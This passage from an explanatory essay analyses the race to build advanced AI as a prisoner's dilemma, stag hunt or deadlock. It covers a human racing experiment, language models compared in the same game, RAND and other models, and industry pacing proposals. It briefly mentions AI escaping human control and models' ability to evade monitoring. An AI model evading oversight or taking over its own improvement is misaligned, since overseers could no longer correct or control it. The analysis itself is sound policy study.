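The setback can reverse this over the whole race. Two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 units each, which is half the prize plus 1 unit for each of nine rounds. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect 68(1 − p) each, where p is the maximum risk. Both players do better by always choosing Safe if p exceeds about 13%, so the race can be a dilemma even though no single round is.

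To meet Dawes's definition, though, Unsafe must also be dominant. If players had to make the same choice in every round, this would stop being true once the maximum risk passed about 51%. The researchers' payoff formulas then give a different game at each level of risk:

| Maximum risk | Unsafe against Safe (T) | Both Safe (R) | Both Unsafe (P) | Safe against Unsafe (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
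| 10% | 109 | 59 | 61 | 5 | Deadlock |
| 30% (not tested) | 85 | 59 | 48 | 5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 60% | 49 | 59 | 27 | 5 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 12 | 59 | 7 | 5 | Stag hunt |

The actual players could change their choice each round, which brings back some of the temptation to choose Unsafe. Against someone who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe move wins by half a step. In a nine-round race, that move creates only a 10% risk of a setback, even when the maximum risk is 90%. Always choosing Safe was therefore never an equilibrium in the researchers' model.

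Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished the experiment. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted less Unsafe play at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The 10% condition, which the researchers added later, produced significantly more Unsafe play than the others.

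The clearest pattern the researchers had not planned to test was that players tended to copy their rival. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had done so in the previous round. This fits the earlier evidence that people cooperate when they expect others to. But in an analysis that allowed some pairs to be more prone to Unsafe play than others throughout the race, the association was much weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance.

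The evidence that falling behind drives people to take risks, the effect in the study's title, is weaker still. The effect appeared mainly after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe. After those rounds, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for a player who was one step behind than for one who was level. This difference was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

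Across all situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything. That may be because choosing Unsafe is how a player gets ahead, so it is hard to separate the effect of a player's position from the habits that led to it. An experiment that put some players behind at random would test this better.

The game also leaves out much of what worries people about unsafe AI. In the game, a setback hurts only the company that took the risk, while a real accident could also harm rivals and the public. Players had a selfish reason to be careful, which may be weaker for a real developer.

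### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, compared seven language models with the human players over the first five rounds of the game (*Humans Are More Diverse*). The humans chose Unsafe 56% of the time on average, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano was close to that at 54%. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano (17%) and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 (22%) and Claude Opus 5 (33%) chose it less often, while three of Google's Gemini models chose it more often (73% to 83%).

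People and models can behave differently even when their averages are similar. Individual people ranged from almost always choosing Safe to almost always choosing Unsafe, while most models kept to a few patterns. A rival's previous move was the best predictor of a person's next move, but it did little to predict the next move of GPT-5-nano or GPT-5.4-nano.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test to another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may have understood the race better or worse than this.

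When the instructions described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, the models that Pham and colleagues tested this way chose Unsafe more often, by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's measured attitude to risk had almost no relationship with how often they chose Unsafe. A model's choices in this game may therefore reflect its instructions more than any settled preference for safety.

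AI agents can also fail to coordinate over more practical resources. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving several users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. On tasks that shared a limited computing budget, Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result as a single agent, 30% as a team whose members could message each other, and 7% as a team whose members could not.

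## Whether the race to build advanced AI is a social dilemma

People who work in AI often describe their industry as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the usual version, in which AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but any company or country that slows down alone risks losing to its rivals.

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument against hopes for a treaty on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all economically and militarily relevant thinking tasks. He thought any government that took AGI seriously enough to worry about its safety would also realise that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". He expected any treaty to be extremely unstable, because either side could easily break out of it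 and each would fear that the other was about to. He also pointed to the poor record of climate treaties, which he thought dealt with a much easier problem.

This argument relies on both greed and fear, in that each government wants a decisive lead and is afraid that the other will take it. If only the fear is justified, the race is a stag hunt, and a treaty could last as long as each side could see that the other was keeping to it. Greed is harder to assume in AI than in most races, because advanced AI might destroy whoever builds it first.

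Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of the problem, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. In the model, competing AI teams can skimp on safety to finish first, and they are more likely to cause a disaster when they are hostile to each other or know too much about each other's progress.

### A race between two countries

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the think tank RAND, models two countries that each choose whether to develop AGI cautiously or hastily. One country is certain to develop it first and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives B. If both make the same choice, they are equally likely to be first, but a cautious country beats a hasty one with probability x, which is less than a half. If either country is hasty, both lose c, which represents dangers such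 as losing control of AGI or a war between great powers.

Haste is always the better reply to a hasty rival, because the country incurs c either way. Against a cautious rival, haste raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. Winning is worth A − B more than losing, so the expected gain from haste is (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is more than c, haste is dominant and the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If the gain is less than c, each country prefers caution as long as the other is cautious, and the race is a stag hunt.

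For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the gain from haste is 16. The game then depends on whether the shared cost is above or below 16:

| Shared cost (c) | Hasty against cautious (T) | Both cautious (R) | Both hasty (P) | Cautious against hasty (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66 | 60 | 50 | 34 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 25 | 51 | 60 | 35 | 19 | Stag hunt |

The gap between A and B matters as much as the danger. If the loser could copy most of the winner's technology, B would rise to 60 and the threshold would fall from 16 to 8. A shared cost of 10 would then make the race a stag hunt.

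This model can't produce a deadlock while c is positive, because two hasty countries have the same chances of winning as two cautious ones but also incur c. If getting AGI sooner would benefit everyone by more than the added risk would harm them, c would be negative and both countries would prefer to race. Abraham and colleagues consider this implausible, but some supporters of faster development believe it.

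### What repetition changes

Developing AGI takes years, so countries can respond to what their rivals do. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, players have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so they have none in the round before it either, and so on back to the start. If nobody knows when the game will end, patient players can sustain cooperation by threatening to defect later.

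In RAND's model, the game ends when AGI arrives, so a country that reaches AGI by defecting escapes punishment. Because nobody knows when AGI will arrive, Abraham and colleagues give it a fixed chance of arriving in each round, with smaller returns from ordinary AI in the meantime.

In the example where c is 10, we can ignore the smaller returns and assume that each country is cautious until the other is hasty, and hasty from then on. A country that stays cautious can expect a payoff of 60. If it is hasty first, it can expect 66 if AGI arrives in that round, but only 50 if AGI arrives later, after the rival has responded. Being hasty first is better only if the chance of AGI arriving in that round is more than 62.5%. Caution can therefore be stable even though a single round is a prisoner's dilemma.

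A round here is the time a rival needs to notice a defection and respond. Aschenbrenner's fear of a breakout makes most sense if a secret project could finish within that time. The calculation is also too optimistic in one way, because it gives AGI the same chance of arriving in each round however fast the countries work, while a sprint would presumably make it arrive sooner.

### When winning is too dangerous

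The August 2026 post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a simpler game, in which two sides choose whether to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. A side gets W for winning and −W for losing. Whoever builds it first has a probability q of losing control of it, which lowers both sides' payoffs by D. If neither builds it, both get zero.

A side that builds alone can expect (1 − q)W − qD. If this is less than zero, it does better to hold back when the other side does. Rearranging gives the condition for stable mutual restraint:

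q > W/(W + D)

If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, restraint is stable once the risk is above 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The post quotes Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence could not work for AGI unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". A threshold of 50% is right only for someone who thinks losing control would be only as bad as winning would be good.

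The game is a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and a stag hunt above it. It is a stag hunt because a side that expects its rival to build still does better to build too. According to the post, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. But we can't tell from the risk alone which game this is. We also need the ratio of D to W, which depends on what leaders value. One commenter pointed out that an ageing leader might find winning very attractive, because superintelligence could let them live more or less forever.

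The model also assumes that both sides have equal odds if they race. If one side instead had a 75% chance of winning, and D were nine times W, that side would prefer a race to mutual restraint whenever the risk was below about 5%, and so would have no interest in a treaty. The threshold for stable restraint would still be 10%, because it depends on the payoff from building while the other side holds back.

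Disagreement about the risk is a bigger problem. Suppose one side thinks the risk is 20% and the other thinks it is 5%. The optimistic side will build regardless of what its rival does. If the worried side knows this, it will build too, since it would rather take its chances in a race than lose for certain. Restraint therefore has to make sense to the optimistic side.

The model also leaves out benefits that a controlled superintelligence might bring to everyone, such as new medicines. If these were worth W to each side, including the loser, both sides would prefer racing to mutual restraint at risks below 10%. They would be in a prisoner's dilemma between 10% and about 18%, and in a stag hunt only above that.

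### Pausing and pacing

A state gives up less by holding back if doing so only delays AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a moratorium after which one state still develops superintelligence safely. In the model, a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that wins after pausing has none.

In their winner-takes-all case with two equally capable states, racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Under their formulas, a mutual pause is stable if a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If it would be more than about 8.9 times as bad, each state does best to pause even if the other races. Between those values, the game is a stag hunt.

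The model also allows one state to be ahead. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, the leader does best by pausing and the state behind does best by racing. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". This result suggests that the leader's willingness to pause is not enough, because the state behind has more to gain from cutting corners.

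Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, and that the necessary conditions may be closer to being met than people assume. Their evidence for the second claim is weaker. They cite opinion polls, open letters and AI safety summits to show that concern is rising, but a government can sign a declaration about catastrophic risk without being willing to give up a lead. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

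In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two companies that care only about profit would slow down voluntarily. Each company can change its speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady fraction of full speed. If the leading company gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. A company races when it develops at full speed and paces when it stays level with safety research.

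The result depends on how the risk of disaster compares with the extra growth in profits from racing. In one example, safety research advances at half of full speed. A company's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. If both race, each company's profits therefore grow faster by 0.5. If the risk of disaster per unit of time is below 0.5, both companies prefer to race. Between 0.5 and 1, each will pace if the other does, but a mutual race is also an equilibrium. Above 1, a company gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing, so pacing is the only equilibrium. If safety research advanced at 90% of full speed, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

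In the lowest range of risk, the race is a deadlock for the companies, although the public might strongly prefer that they slow down. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits as a cost of disaster. As with the polluting industries in Dawes's example, the harm to everyone else gives the companies no reason to make an agreement, so outsiders would have to impose one.

### Seeing what the other side is doing

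Even if the race is a stag hunt, cooperation is not easy, because mutual racing is still an equilibrium and whoever holds back alone gets the worst outcome.

In the August post's game, if D is nine times W and the risk of losing control is 20%, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 44% likely to do the same. At a risk of 12%, it needs to be about 81% sure. The threshold is also higher the worse it is to lose the race. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, the 44% would rise to 62%. Aschenbrenner's worry about being left behind therefore matters even in a stag hunt, since each side needs more confidence that the other will hold back.

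Verification, which lets each side check what the other is doing, can provide that reassurance. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side must also expect its rival to respond to a defection.

Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. In one version of their model, companies can hide their progress until they deploy it. For part of the range where pacing is possible, companies can then sustain it only if rivals discover hidden progress soon enough. If discovery takes longer, a company that cheats can build a lasting lead.

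This seems to conflict with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's finding that knowing more about rivals can be dangerous, but the teams in their model choose how careful to be just once, so learning that a race is close only tempts them to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can use what they learn to respond when a rival defects.

Real companies also have reason to keep secrets because disclosure can help their rivals. The evaluation organisation METR had unusual access to Anthropic when it examined how much AI was speeding up research there. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. An outside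 evaluator can reduce this problem by seeing the evidence on everyone's behalf, but rivals then have to trust the evaluator.

### Many companies in rival states

Abraham and colleagues assume that countries direct their companies. In practice, several companies compete inside each country, and the countries also compete with each other.

Trust is harder when there are more developers. If a company is 90% sure that each of five rivals will hold back, and their decisions are independent, it can be only 59% sure that all five will. With more developers, it is also more likely that at least one thinks the risk is low enough to ignore.

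A government can make all the companies in its own country follow the same rules, but not companies in a rival state. The government's own incentives may also differ from the country's. Roussel and colleagues note that American presidents face elections every four years, which can favour short-term decisions over the country's long-term interest.

An agreement within one country can also look hostile to another, much as parochial cooperation helps one group at the expense of outsiders. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He argued that this could buy time for safety work without sacrificing the United States' lead. According to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing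 The Frontier'*, China called the idea a "Cold War tactic".

### What developers have done

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that eventually had 1,386 signatories. The signatories warned that AI may soon automate AI research and improve faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of this progress. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

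The statement describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, which would be true in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. The request for shared tools is more informative because it suggests that the signatories, though perhaps not their employers, see a possible joint gain from restraint and do not think they are in a deadlock.

Amodei's September essay included one step that Anthropic would take on its own, which was to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. This kind of reassurance requires relatively little sacrifice, because the company can become easier to check without slowing down. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also gives figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees AI agents and how it uses its computing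 power.

Later that month, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, wrote that under the accord the companies were, in essence, to press ahead and police themselves.

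Companies can abandon voluntary promises under pressure. According to the Frontier Voices page *Competition*, Anthropic dropped the core pledge of its own safety policy in February 2026. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the leader gives up the least by pausing, so a leader's support for slowing down is weak evidence that its rivals would agree.

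In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called for legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

The same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies make restraint measurable by adopting common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. They would not cross a limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's loss curve and explained why loss alone would make a poor limit.

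Pretraining loss doesn't measure what models learn in the next stage, reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, gives the example of three versions of Claude Sonnet that had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capabilities. A company could stay within a limit on loss and still race to build more capable models. The limit might push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Each company also measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the trends but not the numbers.

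Kaplan wanted to combine several measures, including models' overall capabilities, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. The combination would be harder to game than loss alone, but the companies would have to agree on how much weight to give each measure.
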